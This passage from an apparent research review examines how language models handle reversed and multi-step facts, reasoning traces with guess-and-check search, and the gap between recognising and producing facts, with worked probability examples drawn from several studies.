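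This suggests why we shouldn't expect reinforcement learning on direct answers to fix strict reversals. In Berglund and colleagues' tests, the correct name was no more likely than a random one, so there would be almost no correct answers to reward. A reasoning trace gives the model another way to reach the name.

### Deductive questions

On the first taxonomy, thinking beat both ordinary fine-tuning and augmentation, by the widest margin on questions that required several steps. On syllogisms, it came close to in-context learning. When the researchers took the best of several attempts at each question, thinking often matched in-context learning, and it gained more from the extra attempts than the other trained models did.

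The result agrees with an independent experiment that more directly tested the effect of writing out the steps. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 sets of facts about married couples and birthplaces. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The question is where Russ's spouse was born.

For 450 of the sets, the training data included the two separate facts and the combined question, answered both directly and with the steps written out, to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243 sets, the models saw only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the combined questions for the test. With 30 wordings of every question, there were 68,580 training examples.

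The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four could answer questions about the separate facts, and they did well on questions that combined them if they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, they scored no better than chance. For the two open models, where the team could measure the probability of any answer, the correct city was hardly more likely than a city from another question.

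One possible reason is that the network's layers process each token in a fixed order. To answer at once, a model has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer and the spouse's birthplace in a later one. If it has stored the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage, it finds "Hay" only after passing the layer where it could use the name. Writing down "Hay" solves this problem because the model then starts again from the first layer with the name in its context.

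But storage order can't be the whole explanation. If the facts were stored in random layers, they would be in a usable order about half the time, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the marriages into the lower layers of Llama and the birthplaces into higher ones, but the model still couldn't combine them. Adding a training signal that encouraged the model to represent the spouse internally didn't help either.

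Models could, however, answer without writing the steps if the two facts had appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The total failure therefore applies to pairs of facts that a model learned separately through fine-tuning, not to every fact in its weights. Chaudhry and colleagues also taught their taxonomies through separate fine-tuning.

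Zhang and colleagues found another sign that reasoning helps most with longer chains. They gave models two codes from the international system for classifying patents and asked for the nearest category containing both, which requires working up the hierarchy from each code. They compared DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and scored the steps from 0 to 1. On the shortest paths, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher, 0.865 to 0.725. DeepSeek-R1 was ahead from four steps onwards, and led by 0.107 at six steps. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 20 questions at each length and the two models' training differed in more than one way.

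### Is it the checking that helps?

Chaudhry and colleagues' design can't isolate the effect of self-checking, because their thinking model differed from the fine-tuned and augmented models in several ways at once. It wrote down intermediate facts, questioned them, corrected itself and tried out guesses, while the other models did none of this. Any of these behaviors could have produced the gain, and so could the additional tokens.

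On deductive questions, most of the improvement probably comes from writing down the facts. The step-by-step answers in Balesni and colleagues' experiment were a single sentence, such as "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." They contained no doubts, corrections or second attempts, yet they raised the models from chance to good accuracy. Checking might still help a model that has misremembered one of the facts, but the basic ability to chain facts doesn't seem to depend on it.

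Ma and Hewitt's traces also give reason not to attribute too much of the improvement to the checks. After reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-20B wrote slightly more before answering (107 tokens on average, up from 94), but Ma and Hewitt couldn't find a consistent improvement in its reasoning. In many cases where training corrected a wrong answer, the model simply named the right answer earlier in its trace. They note that this could still reflect better judgement, since the model may have recognised that it didn't need to think for longer. Their questions were mostly about single facts, which are easier to guess than the result of a chain of reasoning.

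Checking probably contributes more on strict reversals than on the taxonomies. If no chain leads to the name and the model can only propose candidates, it needs a way to choose between them. A random guess from a list of 120 names would be right less than 1% of the time, and the model seems unlikely to do much better without comparing its guesses with the description.

A fairly simple direct test would be to train two versions of the model on the same facts, with the same reinforcement learning, but remove the self-questioning and corrections from one version's teacher traces. If both versions did equally well on syllogisms, the checks would not be helping there. It would be harder to stop the version trained without checks from learning them during reinforcement learning, since a model might rediscover checking by itself, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did.

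### Learning a method or learning the answers

The difference between thinking and augmentation was clearest on the second taxonomy. The thinking model again did better than the others, mostly on questions that needed several steps, although its training had included no reasoning about any of these facts. The augmented model did no better than the one with ordinary fine-tuning.

This is an advantage for thinking, but the researchers had written additional sentences only for the first taxonomy, so the augmented model's poor result on the second doesn't show that augmentation would have failed if they had applied it there too. The 2025 results suggest that it would have worked. They tested whether a model that has seen many facts with their reversals and implications learns to store new facts more flexibly. It evidently doesn't, and neither did the 24-layer networks that Zhu and colleagues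 trained.

Augmentation therefore adds particular answers to the weights, whereas reinforcement learning on traces teaches the model a method it can apply to other facts. A developer with one fixed set of documents and many users might prefer augmentation, because it is done once and the model can then answer immediately. But someone has to decide in advance which reversals and inferences to write down, and repeat this whenever new documents arrive. A thinking model doesn't need this preparation, but it has to search its memory again for every question.

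The second taxonomy was similar to the first. It had the same depth and number of branches, and its documents came from the same process, so the same kinds of chain worked in both. The experiment shows that the method carries over to new names and some new properties, but not that a model trained on neat hierarchies of nonsense words will reason better about, for example, the employees of a company, where the facts are incomplete and the links less regular.

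Some evidence suggests that training on one set of real facts helps with others, though much less. Ma and Hewitt trained a model only on trivia, and its scores rose by 9.9 percentage points on the trivia questions, 4.2 on the Google searches, and 2.1 on a set of questions that require several facts.

### Strict reversals

Thinking helped least with strict reversals. On the taxonomies, the model had trouble using its stored facts when no chain of training facts led to the answer. The researchers examined this more closely with the celebrity test, which consists entirely of such questions. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the name exactly, and measured pass@k for up to 16 attempts. They left out augmentation because adding reversed sentences to the training data would have given the model the test answers.

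Ordinary fine-tuning failed completely, and additional attempts made no difference. A model that picked one of the 120 names at random would be right 0.8% of the time on the first try, and would have a 1 − (119/120)^16, or about 12.5%, chance of being right at least once in 16 independent tries. If the score didn't rise at all, the model can't have been guessing evenly from the list. It may have kept giving the names that had followed descriptions in training, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did in the 2025 tests.

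The thinking model did better than this, and its score rose with more attempts. But its score on the first attempt was low, and in-context learning scored much higher throughout. Chaudhry and colleagues say this is because the model can't confirm a name it never proposes, and its checks of the names it does propose are unreliable.

The celebrity test may also have a flaw. Reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a successful trace, not just the answer. Suppose the model is looking for one person and first recalls another, whom the researchers have set aside for the test. If it then finds the right answer, the reward also strengthens its recall of the test person. The model may therefore have practiced producing that person's name, even though the name was never the correct answer during training.

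For the taxonomies, the researchers prevented this by starting the questions about each one with a different phrase. The model learned to reason only about the taxonomy the phrase referred to, so entities from the second taxonomy stayed out of the rewarded traces. The researchers didn't separate the celebrities in this way. Generate-and-verify goes through many people from the same list, so test names could well have come up as rejected guesses.

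This wouldn't have taught the model to go straight from a description to a name, because the name comes first in the traces. But it could have made the model more likely to guess the test names, and a strict reversal depends heavily on that.

Chaudhry and colleagues don't believe that leakage affected the results. They point out that the thinking model's first-attempt score on the celebrities was very close to its score on strict reversals in the second taxonomy, where they had prevented leakage. This evidence is reassuring but indirect. The taxonomy questions can have several valid answers and are scored differently, so the two numbers needn't have matched even without leakage. Splitting the celebrities into two groups, each with its own opening phrase, would have been a better safeguard. Any leakage would have helped the thinking model, so a cleaner test could only weaken its result on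 strict reversals.

Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that the remaining failure is related to how these models store facts. They think next-token prediction and the transformer (the standard design for language models) lead to a rigid memory in which one item can be used to retrieve another, but not the reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a fact and its reverse have separate entries is consistent with this explanation. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore recommend work on other designs and training objectives, alongside more computation.

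Another option is to change the training data, as Ma and colleagues did by adding identity statements, but nobody has used the same facts to compare this approach with thinking.

### Later models

No one seems to have repeated the whole experiment on a model newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its separate parts have better support. Balesni and colleagues found that writing out a chain of facts also helped the four models they tested. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on one set of facts improved access to others in two sizes of Qwen3, although the gain was smaller in the larger model (from 0% to 7.05%, compared with 10.1% in the smaller one). Yang and colleagues saw gains from reinforcement learning without reasoning in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

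None of these studies included strict reversals, so the evidence that a model can learn to answer them by guessing and checking comes from one model and 30 invented people. A stronger model might do better if it recalled descriptions more accurately or went through candidate names more systematically, but it would still have to come up with the right name before it could check it.

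## How does guessing and checking recover a reversed fact, and where does it fail?

Guessing and checking recovers a reversed fact by breaking it into questions that the model can answer in the order it learned the fact. Chaudhry and colleagues published one successful trace from their celebrity experiment. The model had to name a record-breaking free-diver from the description that the diver swam with the mythical Kraken, but the training text gave the name before the description.

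The model first guesses Cassidy Hammond, recalls that Hammond was the architect of a floating city, and notes that this doesn't fit a free-diver. It then rejects Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, followed by a novelist, an astronaut, a charity leader and a choreographer. Its 23rd guess is Dominic Mullins. It recalls that Mullins was the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, which matches the question, and eventually gives his name as the answer.

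The model finds Mullins by recalling his description once his name is already in the trace. The training text gave the name and description in that order, as it did for most of the people in the dataset, so this step doesn't reverse a fact. The model then compares the recalled description with the one in the question, and both are in its context. The check relies on memory only to recall the right description for each name.

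The question does little to narrow the search. Listing only divers would be quicker, but going from "diver" to a diver's name would be another reversal, so the model goes through a geologist, a journalist and the founder of a restaurant chain instead.

The model introduces most candidates in the trace with a phrase such as "I recall" or "what about", but it writes Mullins's name with an exclamation mark, before stating anything about him. It may have matched him to the description internally as soon as it wrote his name, and written the sentence that looks like a check after it had already decided. That would still be recall from name to description, and one punctuation mark is weak evidence.

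### Mistakes in a successful trace

The trace reaches the right answer. Chaudhry and colleagues describe the model as stopping once a description matches, but here it writes that it has found the answer and then goes through eight more people. It may have learned to do this from the teacher, whose instructions allowed some extra checking for thoroughness.

One of those eight is Theodore Sterling, whom the model recalls as a record-breaking free-diver who reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench. It rejects him because his description doesn't mention the Kraken. Comparing professions was enough to rule out nearly everyone else but would not have ruled out Sterling, so some wrong names are much easier to accept than others.

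The model also returns to seven people it had rejected. When it returns to the novelist, for example, it only notes that he was the writer. It can read this from its own earlier text, so the second look adds no new evidence from memory. The trace contains 28 of the 120 names in the dataset.

The false memories are more serious. Three times, the model gives two people credit for the same thing:

| Achievement | First credited to | Then credited to | Did the model notice? |
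|---|---|---|---|
| Founding the restaurant chain "Global Fusion Bistro" | Bridget Marston | Kyle Northwood | Yes |
| Writing the mystery series "Celestial Detective" | Maxwell Alderwood | Anneliese Worley | No |
| Unearthing the ancient city of Zanaris | Carter Graystone | Cora Bellingham | No |

Berglund and colleagues created the celebrities and intended each description to fit only one person. At least one person in each pair therefore has the wrong description, unless GPT-4, which wrote the descriptions, repeated itself. Not every memory is wrong, though. In the trace, Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of an underwater symphony, which fits Berglund and colleagues' example of him as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies".

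The one correction is hard to interpret. The model says Northwood founded the restaurant chain, retracts this because the founder was Marston, and then recalls that Northwood was an environmentalist. This could be a real check, but the teacher's traces contained deliberate mistakes followed by corrections, and the model may have been imitating that pattern. The two contradictions it missed are more informative. In each case, both conflicting statements were in its context, so it didn't need to recall anything to detect the conflict.

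Some false descriptions may come from the reversal problem itself. For 30 of the 120 people, the training text always put the description before the name. Recalling a description from one of those names is therefore another strict reversal, and the model might produce someone else's description instead. The people in the test all had their names first in training, so this can't explain why the model would fail to recognise a correct answer, but it could make the model accept a wrong one.

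None of these mistakes affected the answer, because they all concerned wrong candidates. A false memory matters when the model attributes the diver's description to someone else or a wrong description to Mullins. The question's wording stays in the context throughout the search, so the model could easily attach it to whichever name it has just written. A trace chosen because it succeeded can't show how often this happens.

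### Two separate causes of failure

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the method's failures to both missing names and unreliable checks. Coverage, the chance that the right name is among the candidates, depends on producing names, whereas checking depends on recalling and comparing descriptions. A model could therefore be good at producing names but poor at checking them, or the reverse.

A simple formula illustrates how they combine. It comes with invented numbers and is not part of Chaudhry and colleagues' analysis. Let c be coverage, a the chance of accepting the right name when it comes up, f the chance of accepting any one wrong name (the false acceptance rate), and m the number of wrong names the model checks before it reaches the right one. If the model stops at the first name it accepts, then

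chance of success = c × a × (1 − f)^m.

The last term is there because the model has to reject all m wrong names before it can accept the right one. Suppose c is 0.6, a is 0.8 and m is 20, close to the 22 wrong names that came before Mullins. If the model never accepted a wrong name, it would succeed 48% of the time. If f is 0.02, it succeeds about 32% of the time. If f is 0.10, it succeeds only about 6% of the time, even though it still rejects each wrong name 90% of the time.

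The formula treats all wrong names alike and assumes that errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster on people like Sterling, so for some questions the average false acceptance rate matters less than whether the model guesses a near-match early.

Pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts is right, depends on what a coverage of 0.6 means. It could mean that every name has a 60% chance of coming up in each attempt, or that 60% of the names always come up and the other 40% never do.

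| False acceptance rate | One attempt | 16 attempts, if any name can come up | 16 attempts, if 40% of names never come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 32% | 99.8% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 95% | 60% |
| 0.10 | 6% | 62% | 48% |

A user who asks once gets the first of these results. In the bottom row, that answer has a 6% chance of being correct, even though the model's pass@16 could be 62%. A user who asks 16 times could get up to 16 different names, with no answer key to identify the right one. Taking the most common name would help if the false acceptances were spread evenly across the other 119 people, because the right name would then come up more often than any single wrong one. It would help much less if the model kept choosing the same near-match.

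Chaudhry and colleagues don't measure coverage and checking separately. The thinking model's score rose with more attempts, but this could happen whether the model sometimes failed to come up with the right name or sometimes rejected it. If the score levelled off well below 100%, that would suggest that some names never come up, or that the model always rejects them when they do.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by sorting the failed traces into those where the right name never appeared, those where the model rejected it, and those where the model accepted a wrong name first. This would take little more than searching the existing traces for names. Unreliable checking plausibly holds the model back, but until someone does this analysis, we don't know whether it matters more than failing to produce the right name.

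For real facts, some evidence suggests that the main difficulty can be coming up with the right candidate. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of answers in the direct order and 74% in reverse. But in multiple choice, where the right answer is already among the candidates, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested.

### One right name among 120

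A check can be accurate on each name and still produce mostly wrong answers, because nearly all the candidates are wrong. Suppose a model accepts the right name 90% of the time and a wrong name only 5% of the time. If it judges all 120 names once, it will accept the right one 0.9 times on average. It will also accept 119 × 0.05, or 5.95, of the wrong ones. The share of accepted names that are right is

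0.9 / (0.9 + 5.95) ≈ 13%.

A model that checked the names in random order and stopped at the first one it accepted would do only slightly better, giving the right name about 15% of the time. For half of the accepted names to be right, the false acceptance rate would have to fall below 0.8%.

The same check works much better with a shorter list. If the model had ten candidates, including the right one, 67% of the names it accepted would be right. Proposing likely names first would therefore help a lot, but that is hard for a model that can't go from the description to the name.

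### Getting the name onto the list

The 120 training examples that asked for a random name were meant to improve coverage, because the model can't check a name it never produces. A small drawback is that the names were drawn at random, with all 120 equally likely each time, so some may have been left out. If the researchers made 120 draws and used the same ones throughout training, an average of about 44 names would never have been drawn. (Each name has a (119/120)^120, or roughly 37%, chance of being missed.) The researchers also added rewordings of their training examples, which may have included more of the names. Using each name exactly once would have avoided the problem.

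Reinforcement learning could also have improved coverage if test names leaked into the rewarded traces. Test people made up a quarter of the 120, so if the model picked names evenly, a trace like the published one, with 28 people, would include about seven of them.

This kind of search becomes much harder as the number of candidates grows. To have a 60% chance of reaching the right name among 120, a model that lists names in random order without repeats has to list 72. If it picked each name at random with repeats allowed, it would need about 110 picks. With 10,000 people, it would have to list 6,000 names without repeats. In the published trace, each new candidate takes roughly 20 words to propose and reject, so 6,000 candidates would take about 120,000 words.

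Even an unlimited trace wouldn't solve the problem, because a longer search also gives the model more chances to accept a wrong name. For N names in random order, a model that stops at its first acceptance succeeds with a probability of at most

a / (N × f).

When a is 0.8 and f is 0.02, this limit is 33% for 120 names but only 3.3% for 1,200. At that false acceptance rate, the model accepts a wrong name after about 50 candidates on average, so it rarely reaches the later part of a long list. Better coverage therefore helps little here unless the checks also improve.

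Real questions often allow a more selective search. A model looking for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could go through actors in order of fame, recalling each one's mother. The invented celebrities can't be ranked this way, so the experiment may understate how well the method works for well-known people. For obscure people, the method could easily do worse than in the experiment, since the model would have to search a far larger population and would remember each person less accurately.

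### Rejecting right answers

The opposite mistake, rejecting a right answer, has a different consequence. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, studied both errors in very small models with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. The models solved multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles without using ordinary language. After each step, the model wrote a verdict on it. A negative verdict cancelled the step, and the model tried again from the same point.

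The study includes a mathematical analysis of a simplified version of this process. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, e₋ the chance of rejecting a right step, and e₊ the chance of accepting a wrong one. For a problem with one step and no limit on the number of attempts, accuracy is

μ(1 − e₋) / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊).

For a problem with n steps, this must be raised to the power n. Yu and colleagues prove that checking improves accuracy whenever e₋ + e₊ is below 1, which only requires the verdicts to be better than random guessing.

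The one-step formula applies to the name search if each name is picked at random. With μ at 1/120, e₋ at 0.1 and e₊ at 0.05, it gives the same 13% as before. The errors add up to only 0.15, so the check easily meets the condition. A check can therefore make a model about 16 times more accurate than random guessing, which is right 0.8% of the time, and still leave it wrong in most cases. This is consistent with the celebrity results, where thinking beat ordinary fine-tuning but was far less accurate than reading the facts in the prompt.

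The condition assumes that the model can keep trying for as long as it likes. Yu and colleagues also work out how many attempts it needs on average, which for one step is 1 divided by the bottom half of the accuracy formula. Applied to the 120 names, with the right name still accepted 90% of the time, this gives:

| False acceptance rate | Average number of names proposed before the model accepts one | Chance that the accepted name is right |
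|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 57 | 43% |
| 0 | 133 | 100% |

A stricter check gives better answers but needs a longer trace. If the model also rejected the right name more often, accepting it only 45% of the time, the figure in the bottom row would rise from 133 names to 267. With unlimited attempts, the right name would eventually come up again, but a trace of limited length may end before the model finds an answer.

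In the experiments, checking improved accuracy on the harder problems that resembled the training data, except in the smallest models. It generally helped more when the models made fewer checking errors. Rejecting correct steps did the most damage, and one version of the smallest multiplication model rejected them often enough to lose much of the benefit. Yu and colleagues conclude that checking helps in practice if models seldom reject correct steps, which is a stricter condition than the one in their proof.

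Memory-based checks may need to meet an even stricter condition. The proof assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that has stored the wrong description for Mullins will probably reject him every time. It may also repeat the verdict it wrote earlier, as it did with the novelist. Yu and colleagues extend their analysis to models whose chance of success falls after each rejected attempt, and find that these models can tolerate fewer wrongful rejections.

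They also tested a method that let the model undo earlier steps if its later attempts kept failing. This helped with Sudoku but not with multiplication. A wrong number in a Sudoku grid can visibly break the rules, but an error in a running total looks like any other number until someone redoes the calculation. False memories are more like the multiplication errors, because the sentence crediting Anneliese Worley with "Celestial Detective" looks normal, and only the earlier sentence about Maxwell Alderwood reveals a problem.

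Yu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. In multiplication, the models became less likely to reject right steps but more likely to accept wrong ones, so the training did little to improve their ability to tell right steps from wrong ones. Yu and colleagues think the models shifted toward accepting steps because unnecessary rejections used up the limited number of attempts, and because a general tendency to accept is easy to learn.

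Chaudhry and colleagues also rewarded only the final answer, so Gemini's checks could have become more lenient in the same way, but leniency reduces accuracy much more in a search through many names. If 90% of proposed steps are right and the model accepts 90% of the right ones, raising false acceptance from 5% to 50% lowers one-step accuracy from about 99% to 94%. In the search through 120 names, the same change lowers accuracy from 13% to 1.5%. Reinforcement learning should therefore have discouraged lenient checks much more strongly in the celebrity experiment, though nobody has measured whether it did.

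The comparison has other limits. The small models learned to check from examples that a rule-based program had labelled right or wrong, while Gemini learned from a teacher's monologues and then from its final answers. Checking a multiplication or a Sudoku also uses numbers already in the context. Yu and colleagues say it is not yet known how far their findings apply to large language models.

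## Are models better at recognising a fact than at producing it?

Language models are usually better at recognising a fact than at producing it, as long as someone else supplies the answer. This seems to contradict Chaudhry and colleagues, who call factual self-verification brittle, because a model that can recognise a correct answer it couldn't have produced should also be good at checking its own answers.

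The idea that checking is easier than answering comes mostly from mathematics. Solving an equation can take many steps, but checking a proposed solution only requires substituting it into the equation. There is no similar shortcut for checking a fact from memory.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives reasons why recognition might still be easier, before testing how the difference arises during training. A yes-or-no verdict takes about one token, whereas a name can take several, and the model has to get them all right. If it had an 80% chance of getting each token right, it would produce a three-token name correctly only 51% of the time. Learning to tell right answers from wrong ones is also generally easier than learning to produce the right one. Psychologists have long studied a similar difference in people, between remembering a name and picking it from a list.

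### What the gap measures

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model verifies answers and how well it produces them. Researchers define it in several ways, which can give very different results for the same model.

Davidson and colleagues start with a user who offers the model an answer and asks whether it is right. Let A be the chance that the model accepts a correct answer, R the chance that it rejects a wrong one, and α the share of offered answers that are wrong. The model's verification score is

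U = (1 − α)A + αR.

If half of the offered answers are wrong, this is the average of A and R. A second, corrected score subtracts the larger of α and 1 − α to allow for models that accept or reject everything.

When a model checks its own answers, the share of wrong answers, α, is its error rate, 1 − G, where G is the chance that it produces the right answer. Davidson and colleagues define the gap as U − G, where U is the share of answers the model judges correctly. A model that approves everything has a gap of zero. But a model that is right 10% of the time and rejects everything judges 90% of its answers correctly, so it has a gap of 80 points even though its checks are useless.

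*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts G from precision, here the share of accepted answers that are right. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap as the rise in accuracy when a model answers each question many times and discards the answers it rated poorly.

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, always gives the same answer to the same question, and can identify every one of its mistakes. The definitions then disagree:

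| Definition of the gap for a model's own answers | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of its verdicts, minus accuracy of its answers | 100% − 50% | 50 points |
| Precision, minus accuracy of its answers | 100% − 50% | 50 points |
| Accuracy after filtering many answers to each question, minus accuracy before | 50% − 50% | 0 points |

Filtering gains nothing because, even with perfect checks, the model could only withhold its wrong answers. It would have no correct ones to replace them with. Real models vary their answers more than this, and Lu and colleagues found that their measure predicted the benefit of resampling well across 144 pairs of models. But the difference between withholding a wrong answer and replacing it matters for facts, because a model that never learned a name will seldom produce it by luck.

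### Filtering trivia answers

Song and colleagues used base models, which are pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Their factual test used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. A model wrote 128 answers to each question and then judged every answer. Its rating was the probability it gave to "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect". The researchers kept either the best-rated answers to each question or every answer rated at least 0.8.

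| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy before filtering | Change when keeping the best-rated answers | Change when keeping ratings of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 6.51% | −0.06 points | −0.05 points |
| 1.5 billion | 13.87% | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| 7 billion | 29.09% | +0.79 | −0.05 |
| 72 billion | 41.45% | +0.28 | −0.05 |

The other models, from the Qwen-1.5, Llama and Yi families, did no better. The largest gain for any model was 0.79 points, and one Llama-2 model lost 2.31 points. But on school mathematics, keeping the best-rated answers raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model by 4.66 points.

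Song and colleagues suggest that a model can answer a trivia question only if its training included the relevant fact, and that checking the answer adds little because it depends on the same fact. Checking doesn't always help even when it is easy. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, but in their results only the largest models benefited from filtering their solutions to four-by-four puzzles.

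The trivia result is limited because it comes from only one kind of check, in which the model gave a verdict without writing any reasoning. The models are also old, and none had been trained to reason at length.

Lu and colleagues later tested 37 models, including reasoning models, on nine sets of questions. The models reasoned before giving a verdict, but checking their own answers still helped less than checking another model's. Checking their own answers helped strong reasoning models least. One possible explanation is that these models had already checked their work while answering, so a second check would find little if the first was effective. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek family's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

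### Learning to recognise a fact first

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six subjects such as medicine and politics. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. They fine-tuned a smaller model (3–4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11–14 billion) from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2).

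The training data contained only these sentences. In the tests, the models had to either name the cure or judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They reasoned before answering. Every verification question came in two forms, one about whether the answer was correct and the other about whether it was incorrect, so a model that agreed with both would contradict itself.

In all eight models, verification improved before generation. At one stage a model could recognise facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. Further training usually closed the gap, faster in larger models, but in the smaller Phi-4 model the gap never fully closed. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

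The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. The models quickly lost much of their ability to produce the invented facts, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and in those that had spent longer learning the facts. A model may therefore fail to name the drug but still recognise it.

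Davidson and colleagues think this could explain why Song and colleagues found no gap. If a model has seen a fact often enough, it can both produce and recognise it, so verification adds nothing. But the best Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the trivia questions correctly, so this explanation requires most of the facts behind the other 59% to be too unfamiliar for the model even to recognise. A simpler possibility is that the studies measured different abilities, since recognising a correct answer supplied by someone else doesn't help a model that never proposes it. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models could improve by filtering their own answers.

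Their test of whether models accept false claims was also fairly easy. They paired an invented drug with a real disease, for example by asking whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. They chose real diseases because there is no clear answer to whether an imaginary drug cures an imaginary disease. A model can reject the malaria claim using its stored facts about malaria. In the celebrity search, it has to distinguish one invented person's description from another's, with far fewer relevant facts to use.

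### Accepting the old answer and the new one

For the last phase of training, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every sentence about a fact to give a new answer. The models, which had already learned the old answer, switched to producing the new one and almost stopped producing the old one, but when asked to verify the answers, they accepted both.

The researchers call this a multi-verse state. It arises because no training sentence states that the old answer is now wrong. The new sentences make the model more likely to produce the new answer, but they don't train it to say no when asked whether the old answer is correct. News often has the same gap. For example, an article about a company's new chief executive may never mention that the previous one no longer holds the job.

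So when a model guesses and checks, two incompatible candidates could both pass. If the outdated one came up first, the model might stop there, even though it would have given the current answer if it had answered directly.

Davidson and colleagues looked for a similar effect in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, then the flagship models of OpenAI and Google. They asked the models to judge whether a particular song held a given position on a given date in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of popular songs in the United States. In the false claims, the song was either a random one from the top ten or the one that held the same position in a nearby week.

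Models accepted songs from nearby weeks more often, and their odds of rejecting the claim were roughly 40% lower with these songs. The effect was strongest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks. GPT 5.4 was more easily misled by songs from earlier weeks, while Gemini 3 Flash made mistakes about equally with songs from earlier and later weeks.

This is weaker evidence about outdated facts than the controlled experiment provides. It remains true that a song was number one last week even after another song replaces it, so nothing in the model's memory has become false. The models may just have confused the dates.

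### Basketball scores and stock prices

For real events, Davidson and colleagues used publicity as a rough proxy for how often a model had seen a fact. They tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024: S&P 500 closing values, which many outlets report; NBA game scores, which fewer report; and winning lottery numbers, which hardly anyone writes about later.

The results followed the same order as in training. For the most obscure events, models could neither produce nor recognise the right numbers. With more coverage, they could recognise the numbers, and with still more, they could also produce them. Models reached this last stage earliest on the stock index and never fully reached it on the lottery.

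For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. When given a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Suppose two friends remember a game differently, one of them is right, and each asks GPT 5.4 about their own version. If the two verdicts are independent, the possible outcomes are:

| GPT 5.4 accepts | Calculation | Chance |
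|---|---|---|
| Only the true score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70% |
| Only the false score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 10% |
| Neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 18% |

The friends would learn more by asking about their two scores than by asking for the score. But comparing 50% with 80% and 88% makes recognition look easier than it is, because a coin flip would get half of the verdicts right, while a random guess would almost never produce an exact basketball score.

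GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the family, illustrates the problem. Across the three kinds of record, it produced almost no correct answers and had a verification score of 39%. That gives it the largest raw gap of the six models tested, 39 points, even though its verdicts were worse than a coin flip.

### The tendency to say yes

Most of the models were better at accepting true answers than at rejecting false ones. Davidson and colleagues measured both at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers. The figures are averages over the stock, basketball and lottery questions.

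| Model | Reasoning effort | Produces the right answer | Accepts true answers | Rejects false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Low | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 | Medium | 45% | 90% | 61% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | Low | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | Medium | 31% | 91% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 64% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | 62% | 89% | 75% |
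| Gemini 3 Flash | Medium | 62% | 90% | 77% |

More reasoning barely changed how many facts the models could produce, and it did not close the gap. It also made the GPT models more likely to say yes. GPT 5.4 Mini's overall verification score rose from 63% to 67%, but the model also accepted more false answers (57%, up from 46%).

The bias isn't inevitable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had practically none at low effort. In the smallest Gemini model, more reasoning removed the bias, but only because the model also rejected more true answers. The researchers compared only low and medium effort, so the results don't show what much longer reasoning would do.

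Some of the models' reasoning hardly checked the facts. Asked about a lottery draw from 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had no database to consult, then assumed the numbers were right because statements in such prompts often match the historical record. In another response, it reasoned that such specific numbers from so long ago were probably made up to test it. Both times, it recalled nothing about the draw and based its verdict on a guess about why someone would ask.

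GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often declined to name lottery numbers, which was sensible because they seldom knew them. But no model ever declined to judge numbers that someone else had given.

### Recognition in a search

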